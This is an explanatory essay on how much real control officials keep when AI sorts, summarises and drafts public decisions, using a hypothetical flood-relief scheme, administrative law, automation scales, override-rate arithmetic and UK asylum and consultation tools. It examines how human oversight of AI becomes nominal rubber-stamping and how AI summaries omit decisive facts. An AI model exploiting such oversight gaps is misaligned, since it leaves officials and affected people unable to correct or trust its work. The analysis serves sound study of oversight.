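# Degrees of human control when AI shapes public decisions and people remain responsible

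## Formal responsibility and actual control

When a government decides who gets a grant, a visa or planning permission, the law requires a particular minister, official, board or local council to make the decision and answer for it. This legal or constitutional duty is called formal responsibility. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps with these decisions by sorting applications, summarising evidence and drafting the text that a person signs. It can also propose rules that several public bodies then act on. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) notes that in Britain the public authority remains legally responsible for a decision that AI helped to make.

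Actual control over a decision is the ability to understand it, change it and have the change take effect. A person can be formally responsible for a decision but have very little control over it, and this was common in government long before computers.

In a hypothetical case, a river floods and parliament passes an act that lets a minister pay relief to households and small firms with flood damage. Ten thousand applications arrive. Legally, every payment or refusal is the minister's own decision. At five minutes each, reading all the applications would take her 833 hours, or nearly five months of forty-hour weeks spent on nothing else. Officials will read them instead, with or without the help of software.

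### Why ministers answer for decisions they never saw

*Carltona – A Matter of Intention* recounts a 1943 case in which the English Court of Appeal upheld an official's requisition of a factory. The official was an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works and Planning. Wartime regulations gave the power to requisition to ministers, and no minister had considered the case. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and there had been thousands of requisitions. An official's decision therefore counts as the minister's, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. The minister must also answer for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

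Under the Carltona principle, an official acts as the minister's "alter ego", a phrase that Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, takes from the case law. Strictly, the minister therefore delegates nothing. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) lists among the basic requirements of administrative law the rule that a public decision-maker may not normally hand a discretion to someone else, with Carltona as the exception. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), the UK's most senior civil servant, still describes Carltona as the core principle under which the service operates.

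Parliament can require a minister to make a decision personally, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly does for certain warrants. Sometimes a court has to infer this requirement. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's two 1975 convictions for trying to escape from internment, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the court read the legislation as reserving that decision for the Secretary of State. The court relied mainly on the wording, but it also considered the seriousness of detention and the burden on the minister, which was evidently manageable because a later Secretary of State had considered every such order himself. The law therefore requires a minister's personal control only for particular decisions, often grave ones and few enough for one person to make. A competent official can make other decisions while the minister remains answerable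 for them.

An official who decides for a minister under the Carltona principle is a human being whom the minister can question, move or replace. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has included a project on automated decisions in the public sector in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the project starts from the view that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that no specific framework covers automated systems. Illingworth doubts that a minister could lawfully pass a decision to an algorithm without first making sure that it decides fairly and in a way someone can explain. If software sorts flood-relief cases and a named official of suitable rank signs each decision, the Carltona principle is satisfied on paper, but the signature does not show how much control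 the official had over the decision.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) analyzes when the right to decide brings effective control over decisions. It calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority. Shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole also remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

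Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and for both of them a higher probability costs more effort. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their interests match. She has the formal right to decide, and three things can happen:

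- She is informed. She picks her own favourite and gets B.
- She is uninformed and he is informed. She approves his proposal and gets αB on average.
- Neither is informed, and they do nothing.

The superior's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort. When only the subordinate is informed, he has real authority, though she signs. She accepts his suggestion because some of the projects are very bad and a blind choice of her own would be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that she is informed with probability E = 0.1 and he with probability e = 0.9. His choice then goes through 81 per cent of the time, and she makes an informed choice of her own 10 per cent of the time.

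If the superior becomes informed, she gets B instead of the eαB she would otherwise expect, so she keeps investigating until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − αe)B. This gain shrinks as e and α rise, which means she gains less from checking a subordinate who is better informed and better aligned with her. Overload also reduces checking. If she supervises many subordinates, the disutility depends on her total effort, and each of them gets less of her attention. Aghion and Tirole add two more factors, urgency and the splitting of authority among several superiors. Their example is a company director who first gets involved when the annual report arrives and by then can usually do little except approve it.

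In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior can always overrule her subordinate and lacks only information. Actual control also requires that a change take effect. In one extension of the model, the subordinate starts the project without prior approval, and the superior can stop it later at a cost. She then steps in only when leaving the project alone would cost more than reversing it. A minister who discovers a mistake after the relief money has gone out is in that position.

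This theory is about people with careers and private interests, and only part of it applies to software. The rubber-stamping result holds for an AI system that ranks applications, even if the system wants nothing, as long as the official has less information about the files than was used to rank them and the ranking sometimes differs from what she would have chosen. The part about incentives does not apply. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in loose supervision because it encourages subordinates to show initiative, but less supervision does not increase a ranking program's effort.

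### What it means to answer for a decision

People often use "accountability" as a general word for good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gives it a narrower, testable meaning. An actor, either a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

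For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, though these need not be formal penalties. A minister's lost career or a parliament's veto would count. Without possible consequences, he argues, the actor is merely supplying information. For a similar reason, he does not accept transparency as a substitute. If the relief ministry published its scoring formula, that might help a forum do its work, but nobody in particular would have to examine it, and nobody would have to defend it. Accountability in his sense also requires the actor to explain a decision after making it. Consulting flood victims beforehand may be wise, but he would class it as participation.

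The minister meets every element of the definition when she has a duty to appear before a parliamentary committee, its members question her, and she may lose her job. A member might ask why the ministry refused one family and paid the neighbours. If she can truthfully say only that a system ranked the two files and an official signed the list, the committee can still punish her, but she has given it no justification to assess.

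### The stages of a decision

Whether the minister could have given a better answer depends on what happened well before the signing. A public decision runs through seven stages, here with the flood scheme as officials alone would run it:

1. *Setting the question.* The minister asks how to help people whom the flood has left unable to cope. She could have asked how to get businesses open again.
2. *Gathering evidence.* Officials design the application form, collect insurance records and map the water.
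3. *Forming options.* They draft possible rules: a flat sum for everyone, a share of the damage, or help for the uninsured only.
4. *Appraising the options.* They estimate what each rule would cost and whom it would miss.
5. *Choosing.* The minister adopts a rule, and officials then apply it to each application.
6. *Carrying out.* The ministry pays.
7. *Monitoring.* Somebody checks who received money and whether it helped, and may reopen the question.

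Real policymaking is less orderly. Freeguard's *Definitions, digital, and distance* includes among the common faults of policymaking a failure to see that it needs feedback and agility instead of distinct stages. The flood scheme also contains two kinds of decision, one about the rule and 10,000 about applicants, and each applicant's file goes through small versions of the same steps. The list of steps is still useful for asking who did what.

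In ordinary government, ministers do little of the work between a policy question and the final decision. Freeguard quotes British government guidance in which policy teams "design, develop and propose solutions" to meet ministers' objectives. This work is slow, which is one reason governments want to use AI for it. According to figures Freeguard cites, about 25 analysts take three months to read and write up a public consultation that draws 30,000 responses.

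### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control over machines came from the military. Marra and McNeil (2016) trace the "loop" to John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist who wanted to know why American fighters beat Soviet MiG-15s. Boyd concluded that the pilot who decided faster and more accurately had the advantage, and he described decision-making as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act.

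Debates about autonomous weapons then sorted machines by the human's role. In Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), a weapon has a human *in the loop* if it needs a human command to select targets and deliver force. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can do both by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the broader meanings now in use, where *in the loop* means direct human involvement in a process, *on the loop* means human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and *out of the loop* means no human involvement.

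In the flood scheme, an official is in the loop if she must approve each payment. She is on the loop if payments go out automatically but she can halt them. If nobody can step in, humans are out of the loop.

All three labels depend on who selects and who acts, so they cover choosing an action, carrying it out and, for the human on the loop, some monitoring. They leave out the first half of Boyd's cycle, observing and orienting, which roughly means gathering and interpreting evidence. An official who signs 10,000 payments one by one is in the loop whether her colleagues wrote the eligibility rule and collected the evidence or an AI system did both and also wrote the recommendation in front of her. DiNapoli remarks that finding a human in or on the loop tends to reassure people. They would be equally reassured in both cases, although the official's control would differ. Some of the finer scales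 of automation that engineers have built also cover gathering and interpreting evidence.

### The preparatory role and the central role

AI has a *preparatory role* when it gathers, ranks, summarises, scores or drafts material for a decision that a person then makes. In the flood scheme, the minister and her officials have written the rule, for example that relief goes to uninsured households with water above floor level. The AI system reads the 10,000 applications, sorts them into likely yes, likely no and unclear, and drafts a recommendation for each, which officials then sign. Huq describes British arrangements of this kind, in which an official receives a risk score or a first classification and acts on it.

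AI has a *central role* when it supplies the policies, rules or coordination that several institutions act on, while people approve its proposals. Suppose the relief money has to cover homes, farms and shops, and three ministries administer it. The system still sorts the applications and drafts the recommendations. It also proposes the eligibility rule and the division of the budget among the ministries, monitors the results, and drafts amendments when the results are poor. The minister signs the rule, the division and each amendment.

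| Stage | Preparatory role | Central role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Minister | Minister at first; later, AI monitoring shapes which problems reach her |
| Gathering evidence | Officials decide what to collect; AI extracts it from the files | AI, across all three ministries |
| Forming options | Officials draft the rule; AI drafts a recommendation on each application | AI drafts the rule, the budget split and the recommendations |
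| Appraising | Officials compare rules; AI scores applications | AI does both |
| Choosing | Minister adopts the rule; officials sign each application | Minister signs the rule, the split and the amendments; officials sign each application |
| Carrying out | One ministry pays | Three ministries pay, on a shared plan from the AI |
| Monitoring | Officials and auditors | AI, which also drafts the amendments |

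Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, based on how much agency the software has. In governance *through* algorithms, people keep the main agency and software carries out defined tasks. In governance *with* algorithms, a balanced partnership, planners feed a model's results into their own deliberation. In governance *by* algorithms, people often end up reviewing recommendations instead of generating solutions. The preparatory and central roles depend instead on which stages the software covers and how many institutions act on the result, so a fairly simple program could be central if three ministries used it to set their budgets.

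The boundary between recommending decisions in individual cases and shaping the rules is not sharp. If officials have time to read only the 500 files that the system ranks highest, the ranking starts to work like a rule, although nobody adopted it as one. In clearer cases, an official who doubts a recommendation can check the file against a rule that her own ministry wrote, but a minister who doubts the rule has to compare it with alternatives that perhaps nobody drafted. Some political theorists regard control over which options get drafted as a form of power in itself. By the time the minister changes the rule, other ministries may already have spent money based on it.

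## Measuring how much control people have

Researchers have proposed finer measures of control than the three loop labels. Some measures grade how a person and a machine divide the work. Others assess whether anyone understands the machine well enough to take responsibility for it.

### Scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that work depends on the degree of automation. Their scale has ten levels, and most people now know it in the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The flood scheme could run at any of the ten levels.

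| Level | What the computer does | In the flood scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An official reads the form and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The screen lists every payment the rule allows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the two or three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The official clicks, and the money goes out |
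| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money goes out after 48 hours unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | She gets a daily list of payments |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | She can look up a payment |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | She hears only about cases that the system flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No official hears anything |

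An auditor could probably establish the level in an afternoon, because it depends only on what the software does and what it waits for. The scale also distinguishes levels 5 and 6, though the change between them looks minor on a screen. If the official is off sick, nobody gets paid at level 5, but everybody on the list gets paid at level 6.

However, the scale gives the preparatory and central roles the same number. If AI drafts a recommendation on each application and an official signs it, the scheme is at level 4, or level 5 if her signature releases the money. The scheme is also at level 4 or 5 if AI drafts the eligibility rule and the minister signs it. The number is also the same whether an official spends forty minutes or four seconds on a file.

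Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single number with four grades, one each for information gathering, analysis, choice and action, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. With AI in the preparatory role, officials write the eligibility rule with little automation at any stage. For the individual applications, automation is high in gathering and analysis, moderate in choice and low in action, since the ministry still makes the payments. With AI in the central role, the rule has the same grades as the applications. The grades therefore differ between the two roles, provided that somebody grades the rule and the applications as different decisions. They also show when an official is free to choose but has only the software's evidence to go on.

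Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Officials who used to read files would read summaries instead, and after a few floods the newer staff may never have read a whole file.

None of the four grades covers the choice of task. A submarine operator searching for a wreck usually doesn't choose the wreck. Similarly, the minister's choice to ask about households rather than businesses is a given in the model.

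Some engineers doubt that such scales are much use even in the field they came from. In a reply to David Kaber, who had defended the scales, Jamieson and Skraaning question their predictive value and describe a "crisis of confidence" in them. If they are right, a level on such a scale describes the arrangement between an official and the software but is a poor guide to how well the two will perform together.

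*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, grades what an AI agent can do separately from what the organisation allows it to do. For example, a ministry could buy a system capable of drafting the eligibility rule but permit it only to sort files. The framework has five levels of permission. At level 1, a person calls the software for single tasks. At level 2, the software gives advice and people do everything else, though Zheng and colleagues note that bad advice can still make human decisions worse. At level 5, people set the policies and agents act within them across the whole organisation.

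The central role fits this scale badly. The AI system only gives advice, which puts it at level 2, but its advice covers three ministries. The scale assumes that as AI takes on more, people hand over implementation first and policy last. In the central role, people still implement policy, but the AI system drafts it.

### Tracking and tracing

A different approach is to judge whether people have enough control to be held responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and find that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their starting point is that a person in the loop may lack the information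 or options to influence what happens, or may not understand what the system can do.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this account by treating the person and the software together as the mechanism. They derive two necessary conditions for human control.

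*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether the output would have changed in the right way if the facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

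The flood scheme could go wrong in the same way. Its recommendations should depend on whether water rose above floor level in an uninsured home. Suppose the system learned from old claims, and nearly all the genuine ones came with photographs. It might then score well on past files by responding to the photographs. To check, the ministry can take the file of a house that certainly flooded, remove the photographs, leave the surveyor's measurement in, and run it again. If the recommendation changes to a refusal, the system isn't tracking whether the water rose above floor level.

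A system can pass this test and still do harm. Software that faithfully applies a harsh rule is tracking somebody's reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a system can be under meaningful human control. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether the system tracks them. An official who thinks hardship should count will find a failure where a colleague who cares only about water depth finds none. A failure can also be fixed without better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and the ministry could redesign its form so that every applicant states the water depth.

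*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which nobody understands both. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

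In the flood example, engineers at the ministry's contractor might know that the system misreads handwriting and expect officials to catch the errors. The officials might know that they are responsible for refusals but believe that the system reads handwriting perfectly.

Part of the remedy is to check the system before handling the first file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who by default defer to a collision-avoidance system when they have a split second to act. Before take-off, a pilot should find out whether the cockpit will let him act as he should, or have somebody check for him. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility for a later accident traces back to that omission. They add that designers have a duty not to make the check unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, an official should find out how the system handles handwriting before she starts signing,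 and the contractor should make that easy.

The tracing condition is too weak for public decisions. One engineer at the contractor could satisfy it by understanding the system and accepting the blame, even if the minister, who is formally responsible, understands nothing about it. A stricter version would require the minister to meet the condition herself or through someone she can question and overrule. Her corrections would also have to take effect. Liu and Xu say that a person's revision of an AI system's conclusion must be implemented, and that software that overrules the revision undermines human control.

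### Positions and thresholds

In *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, Engin (2025) describes control along three dimensions. Decision authority is who decides, process autonomy is how much human involvement the work needs while it runs, and accountability configuration is who answers for the outcome. An organisation can move along each dimension at a different speed and in either direction. Engin gives the example of banks that let AI run much of their fraud detection but tightly limit what it may decide. Several social media platforms gave most of their content moderation to AI, then brought people back after false positives damaged trust.

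Along these lines Engin marks thresholds, points at which the existing kind of oversight stops being adequate. The four main ones translate readily to flood relief:

- *Verification to delegation.* Officials stop checking all 10,000 recommendations and check a sample.
- *Process to outcome.* Nobody can follow how the system scores a file any more, so the ministry relies on how well past scores turned out.
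- *Information to authority.* The system used to display water depths. It now recommends refusals, and later it refuses simple cases by itself.
- *Individual to collective.* The systems of three ministries start to respond to one another's outputs.

A system crosses a secondary threshold, from operational to strategic, when its routine work gradually shapes an organisation's priorities. Engin's example is predictive policing. A flood relief system crosses this threshold when officials have time only for the 500 files it ranks highest.

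Engin's framework captures the central role better than any of the automation scales, because the role crosses both of these last thresholds. The framework is less clear about the minister who signs whatever the system drafts. Engin defines authority as the legitimate entitlement to decide. The ability to produce credible knowledge pushes authority towards the machine, but in this framework it is not itself part of authority. On a strict reading, the minister has therefore lost no authority.

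Engin also acknowledges that the three lines have no validated measures yet and that no study has followed the framework through real deployments over time. Two auditors could place the same scheme at different points, and neither could show the other was wrong. The thresholds are more useful than positions on the lines, because a ministry can usually tell when it has stopped checking every file.

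### What an override rate can hide

A ministry can get a more precise number, the override rate, from its own software. This is the share of AI recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate might mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is passive.

Suppose two regional offices each handle 10,000 applications, and officials in each override 180 of the system's recommendations, or 1.8 per cent, correcting an error every time. In the northern office the system is wrong on 200 files, so 20 families get a wrong decision. In the southern office it is wrong on 2,000 files, so 1,820 families get a wrong decision.

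To tell the offices apart, the ministry needs three other numbers. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. After her review, the errors that remain are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If e = 5%, c = 30% and w = 1%, then 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. She corrects 150 of these, leaving 350, and wrongly overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct ones. The final error rate is 4.45% (445 errors), slightly better than the 5% the ministry would get with no review. If w is 2%, she wrongly overrides 190, the final error rate is 5.4%, and the ministry would do better without her. Her override rate also rises from 2.45% to 3.4%, which a manager might well take as a sign of closer scrutiny.

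Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, which in this example means w has to stay below about 1.6 per cent. The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If e falls to 1 per cent and the reviewer's performance doesn't change, the final error rate is 1.69 per cent, so her review, which used to reduce errors, now adds to them.

The formula counts all errors equally. A family that the ministry wrongly refuses may lose far more than the ministry loses on a wrong payment, so a reviewer who slightly increases the total number of errors could still be worth having if most of the errors she corrects are wrongful refusals. Logs alone don't provide e, c and w, so somebody has to decide a random sample of files from scratch, without seeing the recommendation, including files where nobody overrode it.

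The formula works for individual files but not for the policy choices that AI prepares in the central role. The eligibility rule determines the right answer for each application, but nothing similar determines whether relief should go only to the uninsured, so there is no e to estimate for the rule itself. Even for files, the formula measures accuracy, not control. If the system is almost always right and the official never checks it, there will be few errors, but she will have had no control over the decisions.

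### A swap test

A thought experiment, with invented numbers, comes closer to measuring control. The ministry takes 1,000 closed flood files, so that no family's money is at stake. System A prepares the files and an official decides each one. Some months later, when she has forgotten them, she decides them again with system B preparing them. Then a different official decides them with system A. The ministry counts how many decisions change each time. Because people are inconsistent, the first official also does another round with system A as a baseline.

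Suppose 10 decisions change in the baseline round, 120 when the ministry swaps the AI system, and 15 when it swaps the official. Swapping the official can change few decisions even when officials matter, because ministries train them to reach the same decision on the same facts, and two people who read every file carefully under a clear rule ought to agree.

The 120 changed decisions are more informative. If the official had checked each recommendation against the file, most of the differences between the two systems would not have affected her decisions. If the systems disagreed on 150 files, and those included all 120 changed decisions, then her decision changed with the system in four-fifths of the files where they disagreed. That share is a rough measure of the systems' "real authority", as Aghion and Tirole call it.

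If few decisions changed after the AI was swapped, the result would be harder to interpret. Two products built on the same underlying model might agree on nearly everything, including mistakes, so few decisions would change even if the official was passive. The ministry could avoid this problem by deliberately altering some recommendations and counting how many of the alterations carry through to the final decisions. The test also doesn't show whether the official or the AI is right, since an official who follows the AI may be following good advice.

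The test barely works for the eligibility rule, because there is only one rule per flood, so there are almost no cases to count, and the minister can't be swapped without a reshuffle.

### Four questions about any arrangement

Questions about how a ministry has set things up work for one-off decisions as well as for thousands of files.

One measure of control is who sets the question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, to achieve them reliably, and to change them later. It treats control as relative to a person and a level. For example, a minister who chooses freely among three payment formulas controls the formula, but she does not control whether the money goes into a flood wall instead if no one ever asked her. In the central role, she also depends on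 the AI system's monitoring to learn of new problems.

How much control people have depends partly on who can see the record, which is the material behind an output, such as forms, photographs and surveyors' measurements. Checking an output against the record takes time and skill. An official who doubts a recommendation on a single application can read the file in five minutes, but a minister who doubts the budget split would need data from three ministries and someone able to rerun the comparison of options.

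A measure of control should include how much extra time and work it takes to depart from the system's output. Suppose an official has to clear 100 files in an eight-hour day. Accepting a recommendation takes her three minutes, but rejecting one takes thirty because she has to write out her reasons. She can then reject at most six a day, even if she disagrees with more. If the system is wrong on ten, at least four errors will go through, and her override rate will mostly reflect her time limit. Similarly, a minister who departs from a shared plan has to reopen it with two other ministries while families wait for money.

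*Can the system be withdrawn?* Ten officials spending five minutes on each file could read all 10,000 applications in a little over two weeks. The relief ministry could therefore switch off a sorting system and accept the delay, as long as it still employed people who knew how to decide a case. The system in the central role would be harder to switch off, because somebody would have to write a new rule and a new budget split for three ministries partway through the payments, and the officials who used to do that work may have moved to other jobs.

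## AI systems that prepare decisions for officials

A team leader who signs a flood-relief refusal usually relies on a caseworker's note, which is reasonable if she knows how good his notes are and can send for the file. When an AI system prepares the decision, the accountability question is similarly whether the person who signed had an adequate basis for relying on its work. Public law has a closely related requirement in an authority's duty to make reasonable inquiries before it decides.

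### What happens to a file before an official sees it

Preparing a decision can involve six steps, though a system may do only one or two of them. With each step, the official sees less of the record.

| Step | What the official still sees | What drops out of view | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by priority | Files at the top of the queue | Files that wait, and the reason they wait | Open files from the bottom at random; set a maximum wait |
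| Retrieving and ranking documents | The passages that best match a search | Relevant passages that the search missed | Search in other words; read the whole document |
| Summarising | A page or two of text | Details, doubts and contradictions in the original | Read the original or follow references to it |
| Scoring risk | A number or a colour | The facts behind the score and how often it is wrong | Show which facts raised the score; publish error rates |
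| Drafting a recommendation | An argument for one outcome | The argument for the other outcome | Draft both, or decide before opening the draft |
| Setting a default | What will happen if she does nothing | The alternatives to it | Make her choose actively |

An applicant placed low in a queue has not been refused, so no official signs a decision and there is no letter to appeal against. But if the relief ministry clears 100 files a day, the last of 10,000 waits 100 working days, and longer if new files keep entering above it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has software of this kind, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends which cases officials should take up. There is little public evidence on how officials use those recommendations. *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) covers a report's complaint that outsiders do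 not know how the Home Office uses its AI.

Retrieval systems typically cut documents into passages and turn each passage, along with the official's question, into a list of numbers. They then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The official can read those passages to tell whether they are relevant, but she can't tell from the screen how many relevant passages the system failed to return.

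Summaries have the same problem. If a summary says the flood water was 20 centimetres deep when the surveyor wrote 120, anyone who compares the two will find the mistake. But nothing in the summary prompts the official to look for a fact it leaves out, such as that the applicant is in a wheelchair and can't use the upper floor.

Scores can mislead even when they are fairly accurate. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 flood claims are fraudulent, and a risk score flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the families it flags are honest. An official who sees a red mark, and has heard that the system catches 80 per cent of fraud, could easily believe that most flagged families have committed fraud.

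Losses of information add up when each step relies on the one before. If four steps each preserve a decisive fact in 95 per cent of files, and they fail independently, about 19 files in 100 will reach the official without that fact.

Without AI filtering, however, officials often don't read a file at all, or read it in a hurry after a six-month wait. A fixed scoring formula also treats the same facts the same way every time, which tired officials do not always do. Language models, the text-generating software behind most AI summaries, are less consistent than a fixed formula and can summarise the same document differently from one run to the next.

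### Consult and the replies nobody could read

Public consultations are good candidates for automation because a government planning a new law can get hundreds of thousands of replies. Analysing them manually is slow, often relies on outside consultants and costs up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's Incubator for AI has therefore built a tool called Consult, which DSIT says extracts topics from the replies and turns them into dashboards for policymakers.

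Officials first used the AI tool Consult on responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation* (DSIT, 2025) announced that officials would soon use it on major consultations without reading every response. They would always review the themes and how Consult sorted the responses, using a dashboard to filter and search them. DSIT is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

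In its first live evaluation, Consult got an F1 score of 0.76, which DSIT calls a good result. F1 combines two rates: how many of the tool's labels are right, and how many of the right labels it finds, with human reviewers' labels as the standard. Suppose the reviewers put 100 replies under "cost", and the tool scores 0.76 on both rates. It finds 76 of those replies, misses 24 and adds 24 that the reviewers would have put elsewhere. The dashboard still shows 100 replies about cost. (Reviewers also disagree with one another, so some of the 48 differences may not be mistakes.)

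Consult could therefore be quite reliable on how common a concern is but less reliable on who raised it. Because a consultation is not a vote, one nurse who describes an injury that the draft law would fail to prevent may be more useful to the minister than 5,000 people who object to the price of a licence. Consult could put her reply in a small theme or the wrong one. The original replies remain searchable, but the official has to think of the right search to find hers. Reading a few hundred random replies in full, and everything that fits no theme, would give the official a better chance of finding it.

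The tool also doesn't replace reading when the policy team needs the substance of the replies. When DSIT tried the theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the team identified themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report. That is feasible for 800 responses, but if there are 300,000, the official who signs the consultation summary will have to rely on the tool's sorting and judge its reliability from evaluations of the tool and whatever sample she has read.

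### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview may provide nearly all the evidence in a claim. Home Office caseworkers read the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, and consult the department's information on the claimant's country. They now have two AI tools: Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search, which answers typed questions by finding and summarising country information. Both run on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

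The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with those who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
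| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who would keep the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The trials were small, and the Home Office chose the units because they were available. Only 26 people answered the evaluation's survey on summaries, so the 23 per cent is about six people.

The 23 minutes were a 32 per cent saving, so the time spent on a transcript fell from roughly 72 minutes to 49. Sam Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that these are minutes of reading the transcript, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister then responsible said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. The two accounts are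 compatible if caseworkers read the transcript once and then use the summary instead of rereading it, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The pilot can't show whether caseworkers work this way, because it relied on their own reports of how they worked.

It did find that decisions in a small sample were about as good with the summaries as without them. However, specialists had first read every summary and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The finding therefore applies to screened summaries, but in live use the specialists check only a sample.

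The results of those later checks are worse. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22 per cent) failed. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed that review too, or 15 per cent of the original sample. These figures come from the Home Office's own disclosures, publicised by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

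Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3 per cent of some 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. That total is probably too high, since it covers four full months and the tool went live on 27 April. At the 17,515 cases a month that Illingworth cites, three months would give about 53,000. If the Home Office drew the 203 summaries at random, the first-stage failure rate for all summaries is probably between 17 and 28 per cent, whether there are 53,000 or twice as many, so the small percentage matters less than it seems to. But checking a sample does not help the claimants outside it. Even at the lower rate of 15 per cent, and with one summary per case, about 8,000 unfit summaries would have reached caseworkers in three months.

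The 22 per cent and the pilot's 9 per cent, which the campaigners compare, come from different tests. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. Since the rollout, according to a Home Office disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score there is not enough to fail it. A summary that omits the reason a claimant fled could therefore pass if the rest is accurate and the specialist still finds it useful.

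A caseworker would find it hard to catch such an omission. The pilot's summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the trial technically simple. As a result, some users saved little time. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's output against the source. They can follow the rule to read all the evidence without ever comparing the two texts.

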